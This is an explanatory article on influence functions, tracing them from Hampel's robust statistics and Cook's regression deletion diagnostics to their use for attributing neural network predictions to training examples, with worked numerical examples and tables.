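# Influence functions, from robust statistics to deep networks

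## How much one data point changes a fitted model

An influence function estimates, without refitting, how much a fitted statistical model would change if one of its data points counted slightly more or less. Statisticians developed the idea in the late 1960s and 1970s. Machine-learning researchers now apply it to neural networks, mostly to find out which training examples influenced a given prediction. The model can be as simple as an average, which is enough to show much of how the method works and where it fails.

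The mean of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 is 4. Deleting the 10 lowers the mean to 2.5, a change of −1.5.

Now keep the 10, but let it count with a weight w instead of a full 1. The weighted mean is (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 10w)/(4 + w), which equals 4 at w = 1 and 2.5 at w = 0. Its derivative at w = 1 is 1.2, meaning that the first hundredth of weight taken off the 10 lowers the mean by about 0.012. If that rate held all the way down to zero weight, the mean would change by −1.2. The true change is −1.5, because the rate does not hold:

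| Weight on the 10 | Actual mean | Mean predicted from the derivative at full weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 3.878 | 3.88 |
| 0.5 | 3.333 | 3.4 |
| 0 | 2.5 | 2.8 |

The prediction is nearly perfect for a small change of weight but a fifth too small for a full deletion. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) describes removal as a finite step along a path of reweighted fits, which the influence function approximates to first order from the start of the path. The prediction is also a fifth too small for each of the other numbers (deleting the 1 raises the mean by 0.75, and the derivative predicts 0.6), so it still ranks the five correctly by influence. With n numbers, the prediction is (n − 1)/n of the true change. For a thousand numbers the error is a tenth of one percent, which is why people are willing to use a derivative in place of a deletion.

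Replacing the 10 with the fitted mean, 4, changes the mean of the five numbers by exactly −1.2, to 2.8. This removes the 10's residual, the observed value minus the fitted value, which was 6. Geertsema and Geertsema (2026), in *Influence Is the Target-Response Jacobian Times Residuals*, prove a general version of this for squared error and some other common losses: to first order, deleting a point has the same effect as moving its observed value onto the fit. They also warn against confusing a point's weight with its value. Raising any one of the five numbers by 1 raises the mean by 0.2, but changing a number's weight has a large effect for the 10 and none for the 4 in the original data, which equals the mean.

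### Loss, gradient and curvature

The mean is one case of a general recipe. A loss L(z, θ) measures how badly a model with parameters θ fits a data point z. For the mean, θ is a single number and a suitable loss is half the squared error, ½(z − θ)². The empirical risk is the average loss over the n training examples,

R(θ) = (1/n) Σ L(zᵢ, θ),

and fitting the model means looking for the parameters that make R as small as possible. Those parameters, written θ̂, are the empirical risk minimiser.

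The gradient of a function is the vector of its first derivatives, one for each parameter. At the minimum of a smooth function the gradient is zero, since otherwise a small step downhill would lower the function. The Hessian, H, is the matrix of second derivatives of the empirical risk. It describes the curvature of the risk around the fitted parameters, which is how quickly the gradient changes as the parameters move. For the five numbers, the gradient of R is θ − 4, which is zero only at the mean, and the Hessian is 1.

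Koh and Liang (2017) brought the method to neural networks in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*. They vary an example's weight by adding ε times its loss to the empirical risk, where ε is a small number, and minimising again. A positive ε upweights the example, and ε = −1/n removes it by cancelling its share of the average. The mean of the five numbers becomes (4 + 10ε)/(1 + ε), whose derivative at ε = 0 is 6, so the estimated change from removing the 10 is 6 × (−1/5) = −1.2, as before. The 6 can also be computed directly from the gradient of the 10's loss (−6) and the Hessian (1), and the same two quantities are enough for a model with many parameters.

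Researchers usually check influence estimates by removing one example, retraining the model, and comparing the results. Doing this for every example takes n refits. For example, *Traceable Spectral Inference via Influence Functions* (2026), a study prepared for the Ariel space telescope, used five overlapping training sets of 6,810 points each. Computing influence for all the points took 1 minute and 15 seconds. Leaving out one point at a time and retraining, for only five points in each set, took 1 minute and 5 seconds. At that rate, the full comparison would have needed about 24 hours. The model was an easy case, a network whose training adjusts only the output layer, so the Hessian has an exact formula. For a large neural network, both influence estimates and retraining take far more computation, and nobody retrains a large language model once per training document.

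### One minimum or many

All of this assumes that there is exactly one fitted model both before and after the data point's weight changes. Whether this is true depends on the shape of the empirical risk.

A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. It is strictly convex if that line lies above the graph everywhere between its two ends, as it does for a round-bottomed bowl. A strictly convex function has at most one minimiser. Suppose that two different parameter vectors both reached the lowest value. The line joining them would be level at that value, and the graph would have to pass beneath the line halfway along, lower than its own lowest value, which is impossible. (The "at most" is needed because there may be no minimiser: e^(−θ) is strictly convex and goes on falling forever.)

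Convexity alone does not guarantee a unique minimiser. With the absolute error |z − θ| as the loss, the average loss over the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 4 is convex, but every θ between 2 and 3 minimises it. There is then no clear answer to how "the" minimiser moves when one number gains weight.

Koh and Liang assume that the empirical risk is twice differentiable and strictly convex. They also assume that its Hessian is positive definite, meaning that the risk curves upwards in every direction. Strict convexity does not guarantee this, since θ⁴ is strictly convex but its second derivative at zero is zero. The mean satisfies all of these conditions, and so does ordinary linear regression as long as no predictor is a linear combination of the others.

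The risk of a neural network is generally not a convex function of its parameters. A network passes its input through layers of units, each of which combines the numbers it receives using adjustable weights. Swapping two units in the same layer, along with all the weights into and out of them, changes the parameter vector but not the function the network computes. Every minimum at which the two units differ is therefore matched by another with the same risk. A layer of ten distinct units can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways. Halfway between two minima that differ by one swap, the swapped units are identical, so the network effectively has one fewer unit. The risk there is usually higher than at either minimum, which is impossible for a convex function.

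Relabelled copies of a minimum matter little because they all make the same predictions, but networks also have minima that make different predictions, and chance partly determines which of them training approaches. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, stress that random starting parameters and the random grouping of examples into batches can produce different models from the same dataset. Retraining without one example therefore mixes the effect of removing it with the effect of new random choices. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, add that the risk around a trained network is often flat or curved downwards in some directions, and that developers rarely train a network all the way to a minimum. A derivative may still be informative under these conditions, but it is much less obvious what it is a derivative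 of. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, also cautions that the linear approximation can fail when retraining would move the parameters far from where they started.

### Two questions

Two groups of statisticians studied influence. One wanted to design an estimator that no single point can ruin. The mean fails this test, since changing the 10 in the example to 1,000 raises it from 4 to 202, while the median, the middle number, stays at 3. Hampel (1974), in *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*, used what is essentially the first derivative of an estimator to measure this sensitivity. This group studied the estimator as a procedure for data that nobody has collected yet, and worried about the worst point that might turn up.

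The other group had a dataset and a fit in front of them and wanted to know which points the fit depended on. It is easy to guess wrong by eye. Carnegie Mellon University's *Outliers and Influential Points* (2015), a set of lecture notes, fits a straight line to a small cloud of points and then refits it with extra points added:

| Points in the fit | Intercept | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| Main cloud only | −0.017 | 1.96 |
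| Cloud plus red point | 0.145 | 1.69 |
| Cloud plus blue point | −0.048 | 1.93 |
| Cloud plus green point | −0.036 | 2.00 |
| Cloud plus all three | −0.011 | 1.97 |

The green point is extreme on both axes, but it falls on the line the cloud already follows, so adding it changes little. The red point has unremarkable coordinates but breaks the pattern, and it moves the slope more than the other two. In the last row, which includes all three points, the slope is almost back to its original value, presumably because the distant green point holds the line in place. How much a point matters depends on which other points are in the data, and a measure that changes one point at a time can miss this.

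Cook (1977), in *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression*, asked how far the whole set of regression coefficients moves when the analyst deletes one observation. This diagnostic work shared much of its mathematics with robust statistics, but Hampel's influence curve refers to the distribution from which the data came, whereas someone checking a regression has only the data. Cook (1986) granted that the influence curve had been valuable for building robust estimators but thought that in diagnostics it "may be more of a hindrance than a help".

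Machine learning researchers mostly took up the diagnostic question from statistics. Koh and Liang try to explain a system's individual predictions in terms of its training examples. They measure how a training example affects the loss on a test example, which was not used in fitting. The change in the parameters is only an intermediate step, since a network may have millions of parameters and none has a meaning of its own.

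Papers differ on the sign convention for influence. In Koh and Liang's convention, which all the figures below follow, the influence of a training example on a test loss is the derivative of that loss when the training example is upweighted. A positive value marks a harmful example, because giving it more weight makes the test prediction worse, and a negative value marks a helpful one. Sindlinger and colleagues score the effect of downweighting instead, which reverses the sign.

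The same training example can be harmful for one prediction and helpful for another. Suppose we use the mean of the five numbers to predict a new number, with half the squared error as the loss. If the new number is 1, the influence of the 10 on the test loss is +18. Removing the 10 should lower the loss by 3.6, and it actually lowers it by 3.375. If the new number is 9, the influence is −30. Removing the 10 should raise the loss by 6, and it actually raises it by 8.625.

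The estimate is worse for a new number of 3. The test loss is 0.5, and the derivative predicts that removing the 10 will lower it by 1.2, which would make it negative, and a squared error cannot be negative. The real drop is 0.375, so the prediction has the right sign but is about three times too large. This is because the estimate now combines two straight-line approximations, one for how the mean responds to the weight and one for how the loss responds to the mean. Near the bottom of a curved loss, the second is poor even when the first is tolerable.

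### Timeline

- 1968: Frank Hampel completes a doctoral thesis on robust estimation at the University of California, Berkeley, which contains the influence curve.
- 1972: Louis Jaeckel introduces the infinitesimal jackknife, which uses derivatives with respect to data weights in place of actual deletions.
- 1974: Hampel publishes the influence curve in a journal article.
- 1977: Cook proposes a measure of how far deleting one observation moves a fitted regression.
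- 1986: Cook extends regression diagnostics to small changes in the weights of many observations at once.
- 2012: Security researchers use related derivatives to construct training points that damage a support vector machine, a widely used type of classifier.
- 2017: Koh and Liang apply influence functions to the predictions of neural networks.
- 2022: Juhan Bae and colleagues show that the usual repairs for a badly behaved Hessian shift the estimate away from the result of leave-one-out retraining.
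- 2023: Roger Grosse and colleagues compute influence estimates for large language models, the first to do so at that scale according to Sindlinger and colleagues.
- 2025: Mlodozeniec and colleagues derive influence functions without assuming convexity, by asking how a dataset affects the whole range of models that random training can produce.
- 2026: Sindlinger and colleagues train language models with and without the text that carries a particular fact or grammatical pattern, and test whether influence estimates lead back to that text. On average the highest-scoring examples are relevant, but they do not always contain the fact or pattern itself.

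## 1968 to 1986: Hampel's influence curve and estimators with bounded influence

The mean is the most precise estimator of the centre of a normal distribution, but real data are rarely exactly normal, and even small departures can make it less precise than other estimators. Nagy (2025), in *Robust Statistical Methods*, compares the mean with the median when most observations come from a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1) and the rest from a normal distribution three times as wide. When all the observations are standard normal, the mean's variance in large samples is only 64% of the median's. The variances are equal when about 10% of the observations come from the wider distribution, and at 15% the mean's variance is 13% larger. If the wider distribution is five times as wide as the standard normal, the median becomes more precise when less than 3% of the observations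 come from it.

Estimates of spread are even more fragile. Early in the twentieth century, Ronald Fisher preferred the standard deviation, while Arthur Eddington preferred a measure based on average absolute deviations. Fisher's choice is about 12% more efficient for exactly normal data, but Nagy calculates that two wide observations in a thousand are enough to eliminate that advantage.

Deleting outliers before estimation can be difficult, because an analyst may need a robust fit to recognise them and several outliers can mask one another (Loh, 2023, *Robust statistics*). In a dataset of 47 stars that Nagy plots, four giant stars pull the mean and the covariance ellipse well away from the other 43.

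Peter Huber's 1964 paper on estimating the centre of a distribution gave robust statistics its theory. Hampel (1992), in *Introduction to Huber (1964) Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter*, credits it with the first comprehensive definitions of what it means for a model to be approximately valid. Huber considered every distribution of the form (1 − ε)F + εH, where F is the assumed model, H is any other distribution and ε is the contaminated fraction, and looked for the estimator that performs best in the worst case. In his 1968 thesis, Hampel studied the narrower problem in which ε is tiny and all of the contamination is at one point, which is tractable for many more estimators.

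### An estimator as a function of a distribution

To pose this problem, Hampel treated an estimator as a functional, a function T that takes a distribution F and returns a number. The mean returns the expected value of F, and the median returns the point below which half of F lies. Giving each of the n observations in a sample probability 1/n produces the empirical distribution, whose mean is the ordinary sample mean. This distribution does not keep the order of the observations, so, as Nagy warns, the approach does not suit time series.

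Hampel defined the influence curve, now usually called the influence function, as

IF(x; T, F) = lim (ε → 0) [T((1 − ε)F + εδₓ) − T(F)] / ε.

Here δₓ is the distribution that puts all its probability on the value x. The mixture (1 − ε)F + εδₓ produces a draw from F with probability 1 − ε and the value x with probability ε. The numerator is the change in the estimate that this contamination causes. Dividing by ε gives the change per unit of contamination, and the limit gives this rate as ε approaches zero. A positive value means that a small amount of contamination at x raises the estimate. Plotting the limit against x gives the influence curve.

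The definition also works on a fixed dataset, with the empirical distribution as F. For the numbers 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, whose mean is 4, mixing in more of the 10 gives a mean of 4(1 − ε) + 10ε = 4 + 6ε. The slope of 6 matches the earlier result from upweighting the 10. Upweighting adds to the total weight, but Hampel's mixture keeps it at 1, so the mean is exactly linear in ε. Deleting the 10 corresponds to ε = −1/4, which gives 4 − 6/4 = 2.5, the exact mean of the remaining numbers. The earlier error of a fifth therefore came from how the path was parametrised. For most other estimators, such a change of scale doesn't remove the error.

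### The curves for the mean, the median and Huber's estimator

For any distribution with mean μ, the mean of the contaminated mixture is (1 − ε)μ + εx = μ + ε(x − μ), so the influence function of the mean is

IF(x) = x − μ.

The influence curve of the mean is a straight line with no upper or lower limit. Any contaminated fraction of the data, however small, can move the mean arbitrarily far if the contamination is at a distant enough point x.

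For the median, write m for the median of F and m(ε) for that of the mixture, and suppose that F has a density f that is continuous and positive at m. If x lies above m, a little contamination at x adds nothing to the probability below m(ε), which must still be one half:

(1 − ε) F(m(ε)) = ½.

Differentiating with respect to ε and setting ε = 0 gives −½ + f(m) m′(0) = 0, so the median moves at the rate 1/(2f(m)). If x lies below m, the same steps give −1/(2f(m)). Together,

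IF(x) = sign(x − m) / (2f(m)).

The influence of x depends only on which side of the median it falls, not on how far away it is. The density appears in the formula because the median has to move past a fixed amount of probability, and it must go further where the data are sparse. The formula doesn't apply to the five numbers, because their empirical distribution has no density. Their median stays at 3 until the extra weight on the 10 reaches a sixth, so its derivative with respect to that weight is zero at the start. Deleting the 10 does move the median, to 2.5 by the usual convention for an even number of points.

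Huber's estimator lies between the two. It is an M-estimator, which minimises a sum of losses over the data. The loss for a residual r is quadratic, ½r², when |r| is at most a chosen constant k, and linear, k|r| − ½k², beyond that. Its derivative, ψ(r), is r clipped to the range from −k to k. The estimate is the value T at which the clipped residuals average zero. For the five numbers, with k = 1.345, the estimate is 3, because the clipped residuals are then −1.345, −1, 0, 1 and 1.345. Replacing the 10 with 1,000 does not change the estimate.

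To find the influence function of any smooth M-estimator, write its defining equation for the mixture:

(1 − ε) E[ψ(X − T(ε))] + ε ψ(x − T(ε)) = 0,

where E is the average over draws X from F. Differentiate and set ε = 0. The term −E[ψ(X − T)] vanishes because T solves the original equation, leaving ψ(x − T) − E[ψ′(X − T)] T′(0) = 0, and so

IF(x) = ψ(x − T) / E[ψ′(X − T)].

The numerator is the gradient of the loss at x with its sign reversed, and the denominator is the average curvature of the loss, the one-parameter version of the Hessian. For Huber's loss the curvature is 1 within k of the centre and 0 outside, so the denominator is just the share of F that lies within k of T. (The corners of ψ cause no trouble if F has a density.)

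A distant point thus has the same influence on Huber's estimator no matter how far away it is. Some statisticians prefer a ψ that returns to zero, so that very distant points have no influence. The loss is then no longer convex, however, and the estimating equation may have several solutions.

### Sensitivity and efficiency

The gross-error sensitivity of an estimator is the largest absolute value of its influence function. According to Loh, if a small fraction ε of the data is contaminated in the worst possible way, the resulting bias is about ε times the sensitivity. The mean has infinite sensitivity. For a standard normal distribution, the density at the centre is 1/√(2π) = 0.399, so the median's sensitivity is 1/(2 × 0.399) = 1.25. Huber's estimator with k = 1.345 has a sensitivity of 1.345/0.821 = 1.64, since 82.1% of the distribution lies within k of the centre. One percent of bad data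 can therefore shift the median by about 0.0125 standard deviations and Huber's estimator by about 0.0164.

The same curve also gives the estimator's precision. An empirical distribution is an average of n point masses, one at each observation, and to first order their effects on the estimate add up:

T(Fₙ) − T(F) ≈ (1/n) Σ IF(xᵢ; T, F).

The average of the influence function over F is zero, because contaminating F with more draws from F leaves F unchanged. The right-hand side is then an average of n independent terms with mean zero. By the central limit theorem, √n times the estimation error is approximately normal in large samples, with asymptotic variance E[IF²], the mean squared influence. The argument requires T to be smooth enough that the neglected terms shrink faster than 1/√n.

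For the mean, E[IF²] is the ordinary variance, 1 for a standard normal. The median's influence is always 1.25 in absolute value, so its mean square is 1.25², or 1.57 before rounding. For Huber's estimator, the mean square of the clipped variable is 0.710, and dividing by 0.821² gives 1.053. An estimator's efficiency is the smallest achievable variance, here 1, divided by its own:

| Estimator, for standard normal data | Gross-error sensitivity | Asymptotic variance | Efficiency |
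|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 1.25 | 1.571 | 64% |
| Huber, k = 0.5 | 1.31 | 1.263 | 79% |
| Huber, k = 1 | 1.46 | 1.107 | 90% |
| Huber, k = 1.345 | 1.64 | 1.053 | 95% |
| Huber, k = 2 | 2.10 | 1.010 | 99% |
| Mean | unlimited | 1 | 100% |

Giving up 5% of efficiency reduces the sensitivity from infinity to 1.64. Reducing it further, to its minimum of 1.25, lowers efficiency by another 31 percentage points. This is a strong argument for a constant near 1.345, at least for anyone who believes that most of the data is close to normal.

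The figures assume that the standard deviation is known to be 1. In practice the analyst must multiply k by an estimate of the spread, and Loh cautions that a poor estimate can greatly reduce the estimator's efficiency. The sample standard deviation is a poor choice because outliers inflate it.

### The best estimator under a bound

Hampel's optimality problem is to find the M-estimator with the smallest asymptotic variance among those whose gross-error sensitivity is at most c. The solution uses the score, s(x), the derivative of the model's log density with respect to the parameter. For a normal distribution with centre θ and standard deviation 1, the score is x − θ. Maximum likelihood estimation sets the sum of the scores to zero, which for this model gives the sample mean.

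Multiplying ψ by a constant does not change the estimator, so scale it until E[ψs] = 1. For a location parameter E[ψs] equals E[ψ′], by integration by parts, so ψ is now the influence function itself. The problem becomes to minimise E[ψ²] subject to E[ψ] = 0, E[ψs] = 1 and |ψ| ≤ c. For any constants λ and a, expanding a square and using the first two conditions gives

E[(ψ − λ(s − a))²] = E[ψ²] − 2λ + λ² E[(s − a)²].

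The last two terms do not depend on ψ, so minimising the variance means bringing ψ as close as possible to λ(s − a). With no bound, ψ can equal the rescaled score, which gives maximum likelihood. With the bound, the closest permitted ψ(x) is λ(s(x) − a) if that lies between −c and c, and otherwise the nearer of −c and c. The solution is the score, shifted, rescaled and truncated, with λ and a chosen to satisfy the two conditions.

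For the normal model, the constant a is zero by symmetry, and the truncated score is Huber's ψ. Huber's estimator with k = 1.345 has the smallest variance at the normal distribution of any M-estimator with a sensitivity of 1.64 or less. Since |ψ| ≤ c, the condition E[ψs] = 1 requires the bound c to be at least 1/E|s|, which is 1.25 for a standard normal. Only the median attains this minimum, because its ψ always equals c or −c.

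*Short course on robust statistics* (2025) also applies the theorem to scale. When the standard deviation is the unknown parameter, the score at a standard deviation of 1 is x² − 1, which grows even faster than the score for location. The best estimator with bounded influence shifts this score and then truncates it. The shift is needed here because the score is not symmetric, so truncation alone would bias the estimate.

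Huber had reached his estimator by a different route, minimising the largest variance that a fraction ε of symmetric contamination could cause. His solution links the constant to the fraction:

2φ(k)/k − 2Φ(−k) = ε/(1 − ε),

where φ and Φ are the density and the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. Putting k = 1.345 into this equation gives ε of about 5.8%, and with that much contamination the asymptotic variance cannot exceed 1.29. It is reassuring that two different notions of safety lead to the same estimator. But Huber's argument leans on the symmetry of the contamination, whereas Hampel's covers contamination on one side, provided there is very little of it.

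### Regression

In linear regression each response y is modelled as xᵀθ plus an error, where x is a vector of predictors and θ the vector of coefficients. An M-estimator solves Σ ψ(rᵢ) xᵢ = 0, where rᵢ is the residual of case i. Differentiating this equation under contamination at a point with predictors x and residual r gives

IF(x, r) = ψ(r)/E[ψ′] × (E[xxᵀ])⁻¹ x,

if the errors are independent of the predictors. The first factor is the influence of the residual and the second the influence of the point's position. Least squares, where ψ(r) = r, bounds neither. Huber's ψ bounds the first but leaves the second alone.

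Suppose we use Huber's ψ with k = 1.345 to fit a line through the origin, with standard normal errors and a single predictor satisfying E[x²] = 1. A point at x = 1 can change the slope by at most 1.64 per unit of contamination, but a point at x = 100 can change it by up to 164. This limit grows in proportion to |x|, so the gross-error sensitivity is still infinite. Points with extreme predictors also have high leverage, meaning that their responses strongly affect their own fitted values. A bad point can therefore pull the line so close to itself that its residual is too small for Huber's ψ to clip.

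Colin Mallows proposed multiplying each term by a weight w(x) that falls as the predictors become more extreme, giving the equation Σ w(xᵢ) ψ(rᵢ) xᵢ = 0. If w(x) times the length of x stays bounded, so does the influence. The drawback is that the weight doesn't depend on the residual, so it reduces the influence of a distant point that lies right on the line, which is probably the most informative one in the data, along with that of the bad points.

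Fred Schweppe, an engineer who worked on power systems, divided the residual by the same weight inside ψ:

Σ w(xᵢ) ψ(rᵢ/w(xᵢ)) xᵢ = 0.

When the residual is small, ψ does not clip it, the two weights cancel, and the term is the same as in least squares. When it is large, ψ stops at k and the outer weight takes over. In effect, the residual at which clipping starts is k for an ordinary point and k times w(x) for a distant one. The table compares the terms that three points contribute to the equation, with k = 1.345 and a weight of 1/|x| for any x beyond 1:

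| Point | Least squares | Huber | Mallows | Schweppe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = 1, residual 5 | 5 | 1.345 | 1.345 | 1.345 |
| x = 10, residual 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| x = 10, residual 5 | 50 | 13.45 | 1.345 | 1.345 |

Converting these terms to influences requires dividing by a constant that differs slightly between the methods. Schweppe's form does not reduce the term for the good distant point, and it caps the term for the bad one at the same limit as Mallows's form.

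This leaves open which weight to use. William Krasker and Hampel extended the optimality result to regression. When the predictors are distributed evenly in all directions, the best estimator has Schweppe's form, with Huber's ψ and a weight of 1/‖Ax‖ for a suitable matrix A. This estimator bounds the ordinary length of the influence vector, which depends on units, so recording a predictor in kilometres instead of metres changes which points count as influential. In 1982, Krasker and Roy Welsch removed this dependence by measuring each point's influence relative to the estimator's covariance matrix. Their estimator also has Schweppe's form.

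Bounding influence gets harder as predictors are added. For estimators of this weighted kind with normal errors, Loh gives p√(π/2)/E‖x‖ as a lower limit on the sensitivity, where p is the number of predictors. If the predictors are independent standard normal variables, the limit is about 1.57 for one predictor and 12.6 for a hundred.

### Breakdown

A bounded influence function guarantees safety only against a small amount of contamination, because the curve is a derivative at ε = 0. Hampel's thesis therefore also developed the breakdown point, roughly the largest fraction of the data that can be arbitrarily bad without driving the estimate to infinity. It is zero for the mean and one half for the median. Two of the five numbers can take any values, and the median will still lie within the range of the other three.

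For the median of normal data, the worst bias has an exact formula, Φ⁻¹(1/(2(1 − ε))), which shows how the linear prediction deteriorates on the way to breakdown:

| Contaminated fraction | Largest bias of the median | Prediction, ε × 1.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0127 | 0.0125 |
| 10% | 0.140 | 0.125 |
| 25% | 0.431 | 0.313 |
| 40% | 0.967 | 0.501 |
| 50% | infinite | 0.627 |

The 1986 textbook by Hampel, Elvezio Ronchetti, Peter Rousseeuw and Werner Stahel gives a rule of thumb, on a page that Loh reproduces, that the linear prediction tends to be quite accurate up to a quarter of the breakdown point and still usable up to half of it. The median's breakdown point is 50%, so half of it is 25% contamination, where the prediction is already 27% too small.

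Two estimators can have the same influence function and very different breakdown points. The trimmed mean discards a fixed fraction of the observations at each end and averages the rest. When that fraction is 8.9%, the trimmed mean has the same influence function at the standard normal as Huber's estimator with k = 1.345, and the same sensitivity (1.64) and efficiency (95%). But if more than 8.9% of the data are bad and all on one side, some bad points remain after trimming and can shift the average by any amount. Huber's estimator, with the spread known, does not break down until half the data are bad, because each point contributes at most k to the sum and a minority cannot outweigh the rest.

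In regression the gap is wider. Huber's estimator has a breakdown point of zero if the predictors can be bad too, because one point of extreme leverage can ruin the fit. The Mallows and Schweppe forms do better, but their breakdown points fall as the number of predictors grows, so a small cluster of bad points may ruin the fit even though the estimator's influence function is bounded. Rousseeuw's least trimmed squares, from 1984, minimises the sum of the smallest squared residuals, for instance the smallest half. It can tolerate nearly 50% bad data, but its objective is far from convex and hard to minimise. In 1987 Víctor Yohai proposed starting from a fit with a high breakdown point, estimating the spread from its residuals, and then computing an M-estimate with that spread held fixed. The result can keep the high breakdown point and still reach 95% efficiency when the errors are normal.

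## 1977 to 1982: Leverage, Cook's distance and other deletion measures in regression

An analyst with bad data can use a robust estimator, or keep least squares and find out which cases the fit depends on. In *Linear Regression Diagnostics*, Welsch and Kuh (1977) thought that cheap computing had made finding these cases more urgent. Economists using desk calculators had to handle every number, but a regression package let them estimate a thousand equations while hardly looking at the data. Cook and Weisberg warned in *Characterizations of an empirical influence function for detecting influential cases in regression* that a fitted model may reflect the oddities of a few cases more than the overall relationships between the variables.

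The obvious way to check how much each case influences a fit is to delete the cases one at a time and refit. For linear regression this takes almost no extra computation, because the results of all n refits can be calculated exactly from the original fit.

### Leverage

Put the predictors in a matrix X with one row per case and p columns, one of which is usually a column of ones for the intercept, and put the responses in a vector Y. The least-squares coefficients are θ̂ = (XᵀX)⁻¹XᵀY, so the fitted values are

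Ŷ = X(XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀ Y.

Statisticians call X(XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀ the hat matrix, because it puts the hat on Y. The diagonal entry for a case with predictors x is its leverage,

h = xᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x.

A case's leverage, h, is the amount its fitted value rises when its response is raised by 1. Leverage doesn't depend on the responses, only on the case's predictor values relative to those of the other cases. For a straight line with an intercept, h is 1/n plus (x − x̄)²/Σ(xⱼ − x̄)², so it grows with the distance of x from the mean.

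The hat matrix is symmetric and equal to its own square, so each leverage h equals h² plus the squares of the other entries in its row. Therefore h is at least h², which means it lies between 0 and 1. The leverages add to p, so their average is p/n. If h = 1, the fit passes through the point whatever its response, and the other cases alone cannot determine all the coefficients.

A case's residual has variance σ²(1 − h), where σ² is the error variance and h is the case's leverage, so an analyst who looks only for large residuals can easily miss high-leverage cases.

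If a predictor takes the values 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, and the responses are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the first four points lie exactly on the line y = x and the fifth is 5 units below it. The least-squares line fitted to all five is y = 1.4 + 0.4x. Its value at x = 10 is 5.4, so the fifth point has a residual of only −0.4, while the point at x = 4 has a residual of 1. The leverage of the fifth point is 0.92.

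### The exact effect of a deletion

Write e for the residual of case i and θ̂₍ᵢ₎ for the coefficients without that case. Deleting the case subtracts xxᵀ from XᵀX and xy from XᵀY, so the new coefficients satisfy

(XᵀX − xxᵀ) θ̂₍ᵢ₎ = XᵀY − xy.

Multiplying the old coefficients by the same matrix gives XᵀY − xŷ, where ŷ is the case's original fitted value. Subtracting the first equation from the second leaves

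(XᵀX − xxᵀ)(θ̂ − θ̂₍ᵢ₎) = x(y − ŷ) = xe.

It remains to invert the matrix on the left. Since xxᵀ has rank one, there is a formula for this, which anyone can check by multiplying out:

(XᵀX − xxᵀ)⁻¹ = (XᵀX)⁻¹ + (XᵀX)⁻¹xxᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹/(1 − h).

Applying it to xe gives (XᵀX)⁻¹xe multiplied by 1 + h/(1 − h), which is 1/(1 − h). Hence

θ̂ − θ̂₍ᵢ₎ = (XᵀX)⁻¹x e/(1 − h).

The deleted residual, which is the error in predicting y from a fit to the other cases, is therefore e + he/(1 − h), or e/(1 − h). For the point at x = 10 this is −0.4/0.08 = −5, so the point lies 5 units below the line fitted to the other four.

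To get the influence function, give case i a weight w. The same algebra then gives

θ̂ − θ̂(w) = (1 − w)(XᵀX)⁻¹x e/(1 − (1 − w)h),

and the derivative of θ̂(w) at full weight is (XᵀX)⁻¹xe, without the factor 1/(1 − h). (The counterpart for general losses replaces XᵀX with a Hessian.) The derivative therefore predicts only a fraction 1 − h of the true change. For the mean of five numbers every h is 1/5, which is why every prediction was a fifth too small and the ranking survived. In a regression the leverages differ, and the ranking can go wrong:

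| x | Leverage | Residual | Deleted residual | Change in slope predicted by the derivative | Actual change in slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.38 | −0.8 | −1.29 | −0.048 | −0.077 |
| 2 | 0.28 | −0.2 | −0.28 | −0.008 | −0.011 |
| 3 | 0.22 | 0.4 | 0.51 | 0.008 | 0.010 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 1.0 | 1.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.92 | −0.4 | −5.00 | 0.048 | 0.600 |

Deleting the point at 10 changes the slope almost eight times as much as deleting the point at 1, although their influence is equal when measured by the derivative. Halving the weight of the point at 10 raises the slope from 0.4 to only 0.444, and cutting the weight to a tenth raises it to only 0.65. Deleting the point raises the slope to 1, so more than half of the change comes from removing the last tenth of the weight.

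Welsch and Kuh also worked out the derivative at zero weight, which is (XᵀX)⁻¹xe/(1 − h)² and so overstates the deletion. They preferred to report deletions, partly because these are easier to grasp and partly as a compromise between the two derivatives. (The exact factor, 1/(1 − h), is in fact their geometric mean.)

### Cook's distance

A deletion changes p coefficients at once, often in different units, so an analyst needs some way to add the changes up. Cook took the yardstick from the confidence region for the coefficients. With normal errors, this region is an ellipsoid around θ̂, containing every θ* for which

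(θ* − θ̂)ᵀ XᵀX (θ* − θ̂)/(p s²)

is at most the chosen quantile of the F distribution with p and n − p degrees of freedom. Here s² is the sum of squared residuals divided by n − p. Cook's distance, D, is the value of this expression when θ* is θ̂₍ᵢ₎. If D equals the median of the F distribution, deleting the case moves the estimate to the edge of the 50% confidence region. For an uncomplicated analysis, Cook wanted every deletion to stay well within the 10% region.

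Substituting the deletion formula gives e²h/((1 − h)²ps²). The studentised residual, t = e/(s√(1 − h)), divides a residual by its own standard error, and in terms of t

D = (t²/p) × h/(1 − h).

The first factor measures how badly the case fits, and the second is the ratio of the variance of its fitted value to the variance of its residual. For the five points above, D is 17.25 at x = 10 and at most 0.47 at each of the other points.

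Cook opened his paper with a puzzle about which of four cases is most likely to be critical, given only their studentised residuals and residual variances. With s² = 1, the residual variance is 1 − h:

| Studentised residual, t | Residual variance, 1 − h | t² | h/(1 − h) | pD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 9 | 9 |
| 1.732 | 0.25 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 9 | 1 | 9 |
| 5.196 | 0.75 | 27 | 1/3 | 9 |

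All four have the same overall effect on the fit. With p = 3 and 24 degrees of freedom, D would be 3, enough to move the estimate to the edge of the 95% region. (The last case could not occur with 24 degrees of freedom, since t² cannot exceed n − p, but the comparison doesn't depend on that choice.) They have this effect for different reasons, however. An analyst could reject the last two as outliers in the response, but the first two fit tolerably well and matter because of their predictor values. Cook therefore recommended that regression programs print t, the variance ratio and D side by side.

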